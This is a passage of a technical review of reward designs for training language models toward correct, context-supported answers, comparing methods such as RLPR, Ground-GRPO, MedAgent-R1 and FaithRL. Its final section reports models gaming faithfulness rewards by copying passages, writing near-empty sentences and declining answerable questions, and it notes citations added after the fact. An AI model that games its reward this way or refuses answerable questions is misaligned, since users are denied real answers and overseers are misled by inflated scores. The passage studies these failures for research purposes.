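With the product, the rewards for the two correct responses differ by 0.029, and the lower one is only 0.007 above the reward for the wrong response. The chance use of an unlikely synonym therefore affects the reward more than the error does. With the mean, the synonym lowers the reward by 0.01 and the error lowers it by at least 0.21.

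But the mean weights every token equally, as word F1 does. In a 100-token reference, the same error in one number would lower the mean by less than 0.01, and variation in the other 99 tokens could easily hide it.

Yu and colleagues trained on about 77,000 non-math questions, sampling eight responses to each. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning from 40.9 to 53.6. The average reached 52.6 with a reward from fixed matching rules and 49.4 with VeriFree, which uses the product and accepts only very short reference answers. The advantage over the rules was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 42.3 against 38.5. Replacing the mean with the product in Yu and colleagues' method lowered the score on TheoremQA, a test of science and math problems, from 55.4 to 33.5.

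Leaving out the subtraction lowered the score on the same test by 2.7 points. This is a little surprising, because the subtracted amount is the same for every response to a prompt, so GRPO would cancel it anyway. The difference presumably comes from setting negative results to 0, or from chance.

### Short and long reference answers

RLPR's reference answers are short. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared several probability rewards on both short and long reference answers. They used math problems with a definite result for the short answers. For the long answers, they used mathematical proofs and general instructions, with about 50,000 training examples each.

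The table gives Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B on one math set and on the proofs. They measured success on the proofs by the model's perplexity on the reference proof, where lower is better.

| Training | Math, most probable answer right (%) | Math, sampled answer right (%) | Proofs, perplexity | Proofs, tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 16.6 | 3.27 | 226 |
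| Reward of 1 for a right answer | 55.9 | 55.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Product of probabilities | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean probability | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log of the product | 56.8 | 44.2 | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, every reward worked about equally well when the model chose the most probable token at each step. When the model sampled its answer, as chatbots usually do, the mean and logarithm rewards did clearly worse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the logarithm heavily penalizes confident wrong answers, so a model trained on it spreads its probability over all plausible answers. Spreading probability this way also gives the model a much better perplexity on the math answers.

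The product of the token probabilities failed completely as a reward on long answers. A 200-token reference whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion. The training method in this study subtracts the average reward of the other responses but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so differences between such tiny rewards have almost no effect. The logarithm of the same probability is about −21, which is usable as a reward.

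The logarithm and mean rewards improved the perplexity of the proofs only to the level of SFT, and the model stopped reasoning. The five or ten tokens that remained were mostly formatting. The reasoning probably began to shrink because, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher probability for the reference. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning longer but made the results worse.

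This study therefore gives little reason to prefer a probability reward to imitation for responses of more than a few words. The result may depend on how long the model is trained, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention earlier work in which a related reward beat SFT on long answers after roughly ten times as much training. Perplexity is also an indirect test, because it measures how well the model predicts the reference proof, not whether the proofs it writes are correct.

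### Extracting checkable parts from a reference

A long reference contains a few words that matter and many that don't. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, try to reward only the ones that matter. Before training, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and the reference and prepares three things:

1. It lists the key points that a response should address.
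2. For each key point, it picks keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together they make up about 15% of its text.
3. It writes short programs that check style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight.

During training, software finds the keywords in the response and compares their order with the reference. The score for a key point is

longest series of keywords in the same order in both texts / number of keyword occurrences in the text that has more

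The content reward is the average over the key points, and the total reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Computing the reward doesn't require running a model on the response, so it adds less than 1% to the training time.

In the ticket example, the scores depend on which keywords GPT-4o-mini picks. If it picked only "24 hours", response A, "You can use it for 24 hours", would score 1 and response B, "Your ticket is valid for 48 hours", would score 0. If it picked "valid" and "24 hours", each response would contain one keyword and score 0.5. "Your ticket is not valid for 24 hours" would score 1 in both cases. Adding a false claim that contains no keywords, such as an offer of free parking, wouldn't lower the content reward.

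Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts, with GPT-4o-mini also writing the references. The table shows averages over five tests of instruction following.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT, same 10,000 prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT, 100,000 prompts | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with mean probability (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 |
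| GRPO with a reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| GRPO with key points and style | 31.1 | 39.8 |

Here the reward beat SFT even when SFT had ten times as much data. This is the clearest such result for long responses among these studies, although the tests measure general quality and don't check individual claims. Part of the gain came from teaching style rather than facts, since removing the style checks from the reward lowered the smaller model's average from 31.1 to 28.3.

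The choice of keywords also mattered. The average was 27.0 with randomly chosen words instead of GPT-4o-mini's selection. Training failed when Jiang and colleagues counted which keywords appeared but ignored their order and repetition. The average fell to 17.8 because the model wrote very long responses that included as many keywords as possible.

BLEU did worse than SFT in Jiang and colleagues' study, unlike in Chang and colleagues' main comparison. Prompt selection may explain part of the difference, since Jiang and colleagues sampled prompts at random, while Chang and colleagues used those with the lowest initial BLEU. In a smaller test by Chang and colleagues with 1,000 prompts, the average was 45.3 with the lowest-BLEU prompts and 40.7 with random ones. So BLEU can work as a reward, but the result seems to depend on selecting the data carefully.

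### Checking agreement with a known answer

Developers can also have a model judge whether the response agrees with the reference, instead of measuring overlap or probability. General Reasoner, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues compared with their own, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier for this. Its developers trained the verifier on judgments from Gemini 2.0, a much larger model.

Yu and colleagues tested the verifier against human labels. They sampled eight responses to each question, kept 50 questions with both right and wrong responses from each of two datasets, and measured how well each reward ranked the responses to the same question. This is a better test for GRPO than the usual agreement figures, which pool responses to different prompts. On general questions, fixed matching rules had an AUC of 0.61, mostly because they rejected right answers in unexpected wording. The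 verifier had an AUC of 0.69, and the mean probability improved on it by at least 20%. On math questions, the rules had an AUC of 0.95 and the verifier 0.92.

The verifier's main problems were complex responses and output that the software could not parse. A stronger judge would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the harder benchmarks because fixed rules made too many errors on them. The verifier's lower AUC made less difference in training than one might expect, since General Reasoner averaged 52.0 over seven tests and RLPR averaged 53.6.

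A judge that has a reference answer should be harder to fool with a fluent but wrong derivation than one that sees only the question. In Wang's experiment with math problems, the judge didn't have the correct answer and came to accept more than half of the wrong solutions. Even with a reference, a judge can overlook a false detail next to the right answer or reject a true detail that the reference doesn't contain.

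CANOE trains models to keep to their context, using a known short answer to reward both short and long responses. Its training procedure, Dual-GRPO, matches short answers directly with the known answer. It rewards a long answer if the text leads the model to the correct short answer. In the ticket example, "Since you bought your ticket on 3 June, the newer rule applies and you have 24 hours" would earn the reward, as would any other wording from which the model can work out "24 hours".

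This solves the wording problem for the fact being tested, and developers don't need to write long references, but the rest of the response goes unchecked. A long answer that gave the right time limit and then invented a refund policy could still lead the model to "24 hours" and earn the reward. The model may also already know the short answer, in which case even a useless long answer might pass. Questions with replaced facts, like those in ConFiQA, would reduce that risk.

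### Other right responses

The simplest way to account for a question having many right responses is to collect several references, but this has brought little benefit in experiments. In Chang and colleagues' smaller test with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.3 with the original single references and 44.2 with five references per prompt. Five references did beat any single reference from a language model, which gave averages from 34.6 to 42.9. Jiang and colleagues gained 0.4 points by using three references per prompt instead of one.

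The quality and length of the references seem to matter more than their number. The lowest average, 34.6, came from references by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than most of the others. Its references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut off every response at 512, so the model being trained often couldn't have matched them.

More references can also make a reward less strict. BLEU credits each sequence of words up to the highest number of times it appears in any one reference. If one of five references contains the wrong figure "48 hours", a response with the same error can match it and lose no reward. Several references help with accuracy only if someone has checked all of them, which multiplies the work of writing true responses.

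Another option is to match meaning instead of words. BERTScore should give more credit to a paraphrase than BLEU does, but when Chang and colleagues trained with it on five references, the average was 44.2, the same as with BLEU. The mean-probability reward in RLPR allows for paraphrase in a different way. It depends only on the model's reasoning, so the model can write its answer in any wording. Over time, however, the reward still makes the reference's wording more probable.

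Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, argue that RLPR therefore overfits to its references, and they add a bonus for answers that differ from them. Let R be the mean token probability of the reference after the model's reasoning, and G the same for the answer that the model wrote. The reward is

α × R + β × (R − G), with the second term only if R − G is between 0 and R / γ

where α and β add up to 1 and γ sets the limit. A model that finds the reference probable thus earns a little extra for writing something less probable, as long as the gap is small. The limit grows with R, so a model that is unsure of the reference has less freedom to depart from it.

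The formula treats two answers with similar probabilities as having the same meaning, but their meanings can differ. Suppose the reference is "valid for 24 hours" and, after the reasoning, the model gives "24" a probability of 0.5, "48" a probability of 0.4, and "valid", "for" and "hours" 0.9 each. R is then 0.8. If the model writes "valid for 48 hours", G is 0.775, and this false answer earns a bonus if the limit allows a gap of 0.025. If the model writes the reference word for word, the gap is 0 and it earns no bonus, so in this case the false answer ranks above the true one.

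Huang and colleagues used RLPR's training data and report that their model, as intended, gives more probability to reworded versions of the reference answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six reasoning tests rose from 50.0 with RLPR to 51.3. Nearly all of that gain came from AIME 24, a set of 30 competition problems, where the score rose from 16.3 to 23.3. The answers there are whole numbers, so tolerance for different wording can't be the direct cause. More varied reasoning during training is a likelier cause. Llama-3.1-8B's average hardly changed, from 38.1 to 38.2. Scores on writing tasks, where the objection to a single reference is strongest, rose by 3.35 points, according to a model trained to grade writing.

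## Training experiments that reward support from the context

Developers can use a reward for support from the context on any prompt that comes with documents, because it doesn't require a known correct response. But a supported response, such as C in the ticket example, may not answer the question. Most current designs therefore also reward the right answer, and they differ mainly in how they combine the two rewards.

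In an early experiment that rewarded support alone, *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023), summarization models were trained with an entailment score as the reward, so no reference summaries were needed. According to both automatic metrics and human evaluation, the trained models' summaries were considerably more faithful, more concise and better at picking out the important content. The human evaluation is the stronger evidence, since training on an entailment score should raise such scores whether or not the summaries improve. Roit and colleagues also examined possible drawbacks, because a more consistent summary may be less informative or copy more of the article. Both changes make a summary easier to support, and a reward for entailment alone doesn't discourage either.

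### Rewards added in stages

When a model answers from supplied documents, developers usually want the right answer, citations that support it, and a refusal if the documents don't contain the answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* that rewarding all three at once gives the model a noisy signal. Their method, Ground-GRPO, splits training into two stages.

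The first stage uses 300 questions that the documents can answer. Apart from small rewards for correct formatting, each statement in the response earns:

- 0.5 if it contains a known correct answer, and 0 if it doesn't
- a further 0.5 if it contains a correct answer and its citations support it, or −0.5 if they don't

A correct statement with a bad citation therefore scores 0 in total, the same as a wrong statement. But the second rule applies only to statements that contain a correct answer, so a model that adds an invented refund policy with a false citation receives no penalty.

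The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which the documents can't answer. Declining an unanswerable question earns between 0.85 and 1, depending on how closely the wording matches a standard refusal, and answering it earns 0. On an answerable question, any attempt earns 0.5 on top of the first-stage rewards, and a refusal earns 0. These values favor answering. For example, if a model writes one statement per response and gets both the answer and the citation right on 80% of answerable questions, an attempt earns 1.3 on average when the question is answerable, and a refusal earns about 1 when it isn't. Answering then has the higher expected reward whenever the model estimates more than a 43% chance that the documents contain the answer.

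Sim and colleagues measured the result with Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, citations and the decision whether to answer. The table shows how models that reason before they answer scored on ExpertQA, whose questions were not in the training data. Brackets show the share of questions each model answered.

| Trust-Score on ExpertQA | Before training | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
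|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7 (82%) | 39.0 (94%) | 43.2 (85%) | 46.4 (69%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 (83%) | 37.8 (99%) | 44.5 (81%) | 52.6 (53%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7 (98%) | 28.9 (98%) | 30.6 (98%) | 47.1 (45%) |

The first stage contains no unanswerable questions, and after it the models answered nearly everything. Combining the two stages worked best for all three models. Most of the advantage over the second stage alone came from better refusals, although the models still answered too often. A model that never declined got a refusal score of 23.9 on this test, which implies that the documents contained answers to only about 31% of the questions.

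On the three datasets used for training, Trust-Score rose by an average of 11.5 points for reasoning models and 7.0 for models that answer directly. Some of the direct models got worse in important ways. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering between 1% and 4% of questions to answering all of them, and Qwen3-4B's Trust-Score on ASQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 58.2 to 55.5.

The penalty for bad citations also affected refusals. When Sim and colleagues removed it, both Qwen3 models they tested answered almost every question. The 8-billion-parameter model's refusal score on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, fell from 68.0 to 22.8, the score a model gets if it never declines. For the 4-billion-parameter model, however, removing the penalty generally improved correctness and Trust-Score, so the same reward can have opposite effects on two models of the same family.

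SFT was a strong baseline here too. Sim and colleagues compared Ground-GRPO with SFT on about 10,000 examples produced with GPT-4. Among models that answer directly, SFT had the higher Trust-Score in every case except Qwen3-8B on the two long-answer datasets, where Ground-GRPO scored 54.7 to SFT's 43.0 on ELI5 and 60.9 to 53.4 on ExpertQA. SFT had about three times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same data. Using Ground-GRPO after SFT raised the average on ELI5 by 4.4 points but lowered it on QAMPARI by 9.7. One explanation Sim and colleagues offer is that the strict reward taught the models to list only one or two answers they were sure of.

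### Accuracy that counts only with support

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) trains a medical model using a gate, which makes one reward conditional on another. The model searches clinical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, then writes a short explanation and an answer. Each sentence of the explanation must cite the search results that support it.

The total reward is

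accuracy × gate + 0.5 × faithfulness + 0.2 × relevance of the searches − 0.1 × share of the search budget used

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To calculate faithfulness, an entailment checker compares each claim in the explanation with the results it cites and keeps the highest probability of support for each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, faithfulness is the average of these probabilities and the gate is 1. If any claim scores lower or has no citation, faithfulness is −0.5 and the gate is 0, so a right answer adds nothing to the reward.

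The penalty for searching discourages the model from collecting many results and citing them all to raise the chance that one passes. If the model doesn't search, it has nothing to cite and cannot pass the gate.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 38,000 examples that had passed a similar check, then applied GRPO with different rewards. In the table, accuracy is the average over four sets of medical exam questions. The next column gives the share of claims that had no citation or whose citations did not support them. The last column compares the explanations with lists of claims that physicians wrote for 800 of the questions.

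| Training | Accuracy (%) | Claims uncited or unsupported (%) | Overlap with physicians' claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, faithfulness added without the gate | 75.0 | 12.8 | 74.2 |
| GRPO, full reward with the gate | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Training on accuracy alone nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims, even though the model had first been trained on examples selected for good support. The full reward reduced that share to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. The pattern was the same in a 14-billion-parameter model, where the share of unsupported claims was 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 30.5% after training on accuracy alone and 4.3% with the full reward.

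One case concerns a man with diabetes who had survived a heart attack. The model trained on accuracy alone correctly recommended metformin and empagliflozin. To justify empagliflozin, it wrote, without a citation, that a trial had found 38% fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial had found 14% fewer such events, and the 38% reduction was in deaths from cardiovascular causes. A doctor who relied on the explanation would overestimate the drug's benefit.

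True statements without a citation also count toward the 31.8%, so it is not a rate of false claims. One uncited remark in the same explanation, about the kidney function at which doctors may still prescribe the drug, broadly agrees with a source that the other model retrieved.

### A sum and a gate compared

The ticket example shows how the gate changes what GRPO reinforces. Suppose the model writes a group of four responses, each with an explanation and an answer:

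- Right and supported: it cites the rule for tickets bought from 1 June and answers "24 hours".
- Right but unsupported: it claims that all city tickets last 24 hours, which the passage doesn't say, and answers "24 hours".
- Wrong but supported: it cites the rule for older tickets and answers "until midnight".
- Wrong and unsupported: it claims that the company has extended its tickets and answers "48 hours".

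Suppose the supported explanations have a faithfulness of 0.9 and the others −0.5, and faithfulness has a weight of 0.5, as in Chen and colleagues' work. The search terms are the same for all four responses, so they can be left out. The correct but unsupported response gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 from a sum, but −0.25 with the gate.

| Response | Reward, sum | Advantage, sum | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate |
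|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and supported | 1.45 | +1.39 | 1.45 | +1.58 |
| Right but unsupported | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.86 |
| Wrong but supported | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0.45 | +0.14 |
| Wrong and unsupported | −0.25 | −1.39 | −0.25 | −0.86 |

Training with the sum makes the unsupported explanation more probable because the answer after it is right, while training with the gate makes it less probable. However, the gate ranks the "until midnight" response above the "24 hours" response, even though the passenger is better off hearing "24 hours" with a bad reason. This may be acceptable in medicine if a doctor checks the explanation before acting, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot whose users read only the answer.

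A gate can also leave a weak model with no training signal. If all four explanations contained an unsupported claim, all four rewards would be −0.25 and every advantage would be 0, even if one answer was right. A sum would still give the right answer a higher reward. The initial SFT is therefore important, because the model must already write some explanations that pass the gate.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the rise to 12.8% that the gate is necessary. Their experiment shows that the gate helps when faithfulness has a weight of 0.5, but a sum with a larger weight might work as well without the gate. With a weight of 1, the right but unsupported response would earn 0.5 and the wrong but supported one 0.9, which is the same order the gate produces. Chen and colleagues tried weights up to 1, but only with the gate.

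Checker errors matter more with a gate than with an average. On 200 labeled pairs, the checker caught 84.2% of the unsupported claims but also rejected some supported ones. If it wrongly rejected 5% of supported claims, independently of each other, an explanation whose claims are all supported would pass 86% of the time with three claims and 60% of the time with ten. A model can therefore raise its reward by making fewer claims, even if it omits claims the reader needs.

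### Credit for single reasoning steps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a mistake in one step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected reasoning by ten models on questions about supplied texts and had people label each step. A step counts as faithful if the context supports everything it introduces or if it follows logically from the context. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer, so a reward for the final answer would have reinforced their unfaithful steps along with the sound ones. The rate in ordinary use could differ, because Pham and colleagues chose responses on which three LLM judges had disagreed.

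A gate or an average gives the whole response one reward, so training penalizes the sound steps in a rejected explanation along with the unsound ones. Step-level methods let training treat each sentence separately. Two such methods from 2026, developed by different teams, are both called FaithRL but work differently.

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that need facts from several documents, with datasets that list the documents each question requires. A step counts as faithful only if it relies on the listed documents. If the two ticket rules were in separate documents, a step that repeated the rule for older tickets would fail, even though it is true and a document supports it. This requirement addresses the weakness that response C benefits from.

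The method first computes a GRPO advantage for the whole response, then applies it selectively:

- If the advantage is positive, only the faithful steps receive it.
- If the advantage is negative, only the unfaithful steps receive it.

Training therefore no longer reinforces unsupported steps that lead to a right answer or penalizes sound steps that lead to a wrong one. The method has a setting that gives these steps part of the advantage, but Gui and colleagues got their best results with that part set to zero.

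They also changed the reward for the answer. If the starting model answers a share x of the questions correctly and a share y wrongly, the reward is y for a right answer, −x for a wrong answer, and 0 for an unnecessary refusal. A correct refusal counts as a right answer. On an answerable question, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p × y − (1 − p) × x, so guessing is better than refusing only if p is above x / (x + y). Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% right and 32.8% wrong on MuSiQue-Full, one of the test sets. At these rates, guessing would be better only if the model had more than a 62% chance of being right.

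The table shows how much each part contributed for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three datasets. The remaining responses were unnecessary refusals.

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| GRPO with the new answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with step credit | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| Both | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the answer reward, which scores a wrong guess below a refusal. Step credit then recovered most of the right answers lost to this reward. During training, the share of faithful steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while plain GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. On math problems, which were not part of the training, the share rose by only 6.5 points.

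The method needs a list of the required documents for every training question, and few companies have such lists for their own files. Gui and colleagues made questions unanswerable by removing a required document, which also gave them a clear standard for when the model should decline to answer.

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) do not use the list. Their method, FaithRL, uses HHEM-2.1, a small checker, to compare each sentence of the reasoning with the whole context. A sentence gets +1 if it is supported and the final answer is right, and −1 otherwise. FaithRL therefore penalizes unsupported sentences even when the answer is right, whereas Gui and colleagues only withhold credit for them. The reward also penalizes repetition, because the model could otherwise collect points for supported sentences that add nothing.

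In the second part of the method, resampling, the software cuts the response just before a sentence the checker finds unsupported and has the model continue from there. In the ticket example, the model might write "The passenger bought the ticket on 3 June" and then "Tickets bought from 1 June last 48 hours". The software would keep the first sentence and have the model write a new continuation. Both versions begin the same way, so any difference in their rewards must come from the text after the cut, and training can act on that text.

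Nie and colleagues trained three very small models and tested them on five sets of questions with supplied texts. An LLM judged whether the texts supported each answer, and word F1 measured the answer's overlap with the known answer.

| Average over five datasets | Supported answers (%) | F1 with the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, untrained | 66.2 | 44.9 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 |
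| FaithRL | 79.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 81.3 | 60.2 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| FaithRL | 83.5 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| GRPO, right answers only | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| FaithRL | 91.5 | 73.7 |

Training Qwen3-1.7B on correct answers alone lowered support by more than eight points and hardly changed F1. FaithRL avoided that loss but raised support only 1.4 points above the untrained model's level. The improvement was largest for the DeepSeek model, which started with the lowest scores.

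Resampling appears to matter more than the sentence rewards. Without resampling, 67.2% of the DeepSeek model's answers were supported, hardly more than before training and ten points lower than with plain GRPO. Apparently the model needed an example of a better continuation from the same point, as well as a label on the bad sentence.

The reasoning also improved. When the DeepSeek model answered correctly on news articles, 7.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were unsupported, down from 21.0%. To test whether such sentences do harm, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false statements in the untrained models' reasoning. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of these questions and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are high partly because the researchers generated five candidate questions per case and kept the one with the most errors. Still, they show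 that a mistake that was harmless for one question can produce a wrong answer to the next.

Pham and colleagues also report that adding a step-level faithfulness signal to reinforcement learning improved both task accuracy and the reliability of the reasoning. In their labeled data, at least 98% of the errors on logic-exam questions were faults of inference, such as treating a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Sentence-by-sentence checkers may have difficulty with these errors, because catching them requires following the argument, not just finding a similar sentence in the text.

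### Support without influence

Evidence can support an answer without having caused it. A model that already knows the company's rules might decide on "24 hours", then search for a document that agrees and cite it. Its explanation would pass every check described here, because the checkers are given only the finished text and the documents. Pham and colleagues distinguish context faithfulness, where the evidence supports the answer, from process faithfulness, where the evidence caused it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce support but not influence. Influence measures such as PMI-Faith come closer to testing whether the documents affected the answer, but none of these training rewards includes one.

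After training, Chen and colleagues tested whether the search results influenced the model's answers. They replaced the results with ones for unrelated questions, or with a note that the search had found nothing, and measured how often the model still answered correctly.

| Accuracy (%) | Normal results | Unrelated results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
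| GRPO, full reward with the gate | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

When given unrelated results, the model trained on accuracy alone lost about 5 points and the one trained with the gate lost about 17. The reward for support therefore seems to have increased the influence of the evidence as well, at least on average. The exact drops are uncertain because the researchers describe a test on 800 questions, but their figures for normal results match the averages over the complete test sets.

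Chen and colleagues read this as proof that the model genuinely depends on the evidence. But the model is instructed to say when the evidence is insufficient, and the gate penalizes claims that the results don't support. When given unrelated results, the model may therefore have declined to answer or hedged, while the other model answered from memory. This would also lower accuracy, but it would mean that the evidence affects whether the model commits to an answer, not which answer it would give. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would help to distinguish the two explanations.

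Whatever the cause, the dependence lowers accuracy when the search fails. With no search results, the model trained on accuracy alone scored 13 points higher in accuracy than the one trained with the gate. A developer who expects poor search results may prefer the accuracy-only model's answers, provided that it doesn't invent support for them.

Sim and colleagues found a related gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer. Asked who had scored the most goals in world football, one model reasoned that the answer was Josef Bican with 805 goals and named its sources, then replied that it could not find an answer. To reduce such cases, they added a reward for reasoning that entails the final decision to answer or decline. The reasoning and the decision matched 8% more often on average, but Trust-Score fell by 1.2%. Because this reward still compares only pieces of text, it can make the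 reasoning agree with the decision without making the decision depend on the reasoning.

### Model sizes and evaluators

The largest model in these recent experiments has 14 billion parameters, and most have between 0.6 and 9 billion. Small models can be trained on modest hardware, but they also have more room to improve. Qwen3-1.7B started with 90% of its answers supported and improved little, which suggests that a large current model might improve even less on similar questions. But a large model has more knowledge to answer from, so it may be more likely to cite documents it hasn't used. These experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

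The effect of training on right answers alone varies more than the papers' warnings suggest. Chen and colleagues saw unsupported claims nearly double in their medical model, Gui and colleagues saw little change in the share of faithful steps, and Nie and colleagues saw support for answers fall in two models and rise in one. The medical model had the most room for careless claims because it chose its own searches and had to write an explanation that didn't count toward the accuracy reward. Developers can't assume that their own model will behave like the medical one, but they can easily find out by running the checker on responses from before and after training.

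Gains are more convincing when they are measured independently of the training reward. Gui and colleagues counted faithful steps during training, apparently with the same verifier that decided which steps received credit, so a rise in that count shows that the model learned to satisfy the verifier. The smaller gain on math problems is better evidence of more careful reasoning, because another language model compared the steps with worked solutions. Sim and colleagues used known answers and standard refusals both to train and to evaluate, which favors a model that has learned the expected format.

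Nie and colleagues trained with HHEM-2.1 but used Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, to judge the reasoning afterwards. They call for more human evaluation because LLM judges have their own biases.

Chen and colleagues checked their results most thoroughly. They used a small entailment model for the reward and GPT-5.5 for the evaluation, and confirmed the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two physicians then judged 300 cited claims and found that 29.9% were unsupported for the model trained on accuracy alone and 5.2% for the one trained with the gate. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had flagged, so these percentages confirm the direction of the difference but don't estimate the rates in ordinary use. Both judges also applied the reward's definition of support, that each claim must follow from its own citation. An explanation can meet that definition while leaving out a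 caveat or stressing the wrong result, and Chen and colleagues say their checker may miss both. The comparison with the physicians' own lists of claims is a broader test because missing evidence lowers the score. On that test, adding the gate raised the F1 from 74.2 to 82.6.

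## How trained models raise the score without giving better answers

Developers reward a model when the context supports its statements because they want the model's own statements to become more reliable. But a model can also earn a higher reward by copying the documents, writing less, adding sentences with no content, declining to answer, or making true statements unrelated to the question. Models have done all five in recent experiments.

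### Copying

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and up to five retrieved passages and asked for a long answer. The reward, R, was the share of the answer's sentences that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model judged supported. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also occur in the passages.

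Checkers rarely reject copied sentences. Before any training, the checker rejected the models' own sentences 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the dataset. Human annotators found a similar gap in RAGTruth's responses, with errors in 12.2% of the models' own sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones.

Let ρ be the share of sentences in an answer that are copies, s_c the share of those copies that the checker supports, and s_a the same share for the sentences the model wrote itself. An answer of n sentences then has ρn × s_c supported copies and (1 − ρ)n × s_a supported sentences of the model's own. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

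R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Suppose the model's own sentences score s_a = 0.80 on average and copied sentences score s_c = 0.95. Raising the share of copied sentences, ρ, from 0.4 to 0.7 then lifts the overall score R from 0.86 to 0.905, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. To reach 0.905 without copying more, the model would have to reduce the error rate of its own sentences from 20% to 12.5%, which is much harder to learn.

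Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R and tested it on ASQA. In the table, a sentence is "empty" if the question alone would support it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match is the share of known short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Exact match (%) | Words per answer | Copied words (%) | Refusals (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
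|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 74 | 38.8 | 6.1 | 21.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 14 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 60 | 39.2 | 14.7 | 28.5 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2 | 37 | 11.8 | 64.5 | 67.4 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 56 | 53.4 | 1.7 | 16.9 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. Copying nearly doubled, average length fell from 74 words to 14, and the model gave far fewer of the known answers. By the end of training, 81% of its answers consisted entirely of copied sentences. A single copied sentence earns the maximum score, and any further sentence can only lower it.

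After plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B wrote uninformative sentences, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." It reached a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of 0.5%.

### Penalties that led to other shortcuts

To discourage copying, Pham and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, set so that a copied sentence would receive no more reward on average than one in the model's own words. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model declined 64.5% of the questions, with replies such as "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." These replies avoid the penalty because they copy nothing. The average reward was 92.0, which would be impossible if the refusals had scored 0, so the checker must have accepted most of them as supported.

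Across all the models and datasets in the study, 47.2% of the refusals after training with the copy penalty were wrong because the passages contained at least a partial answer, according to an LLM judge.

With only a KL penalty, Qwen3.5-9B copied about as much as before training, but its refusals more than doubled and its answers became shorter and emptier. DPO on pairs ranked by R increased copying to 53.4%. Copying still rose to 44.9% when the two answers in each pair copied almost equally, so training the model to prefer better-supported answers was enough to move it toward the documents' wording.

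### Why a KL penalty need not help

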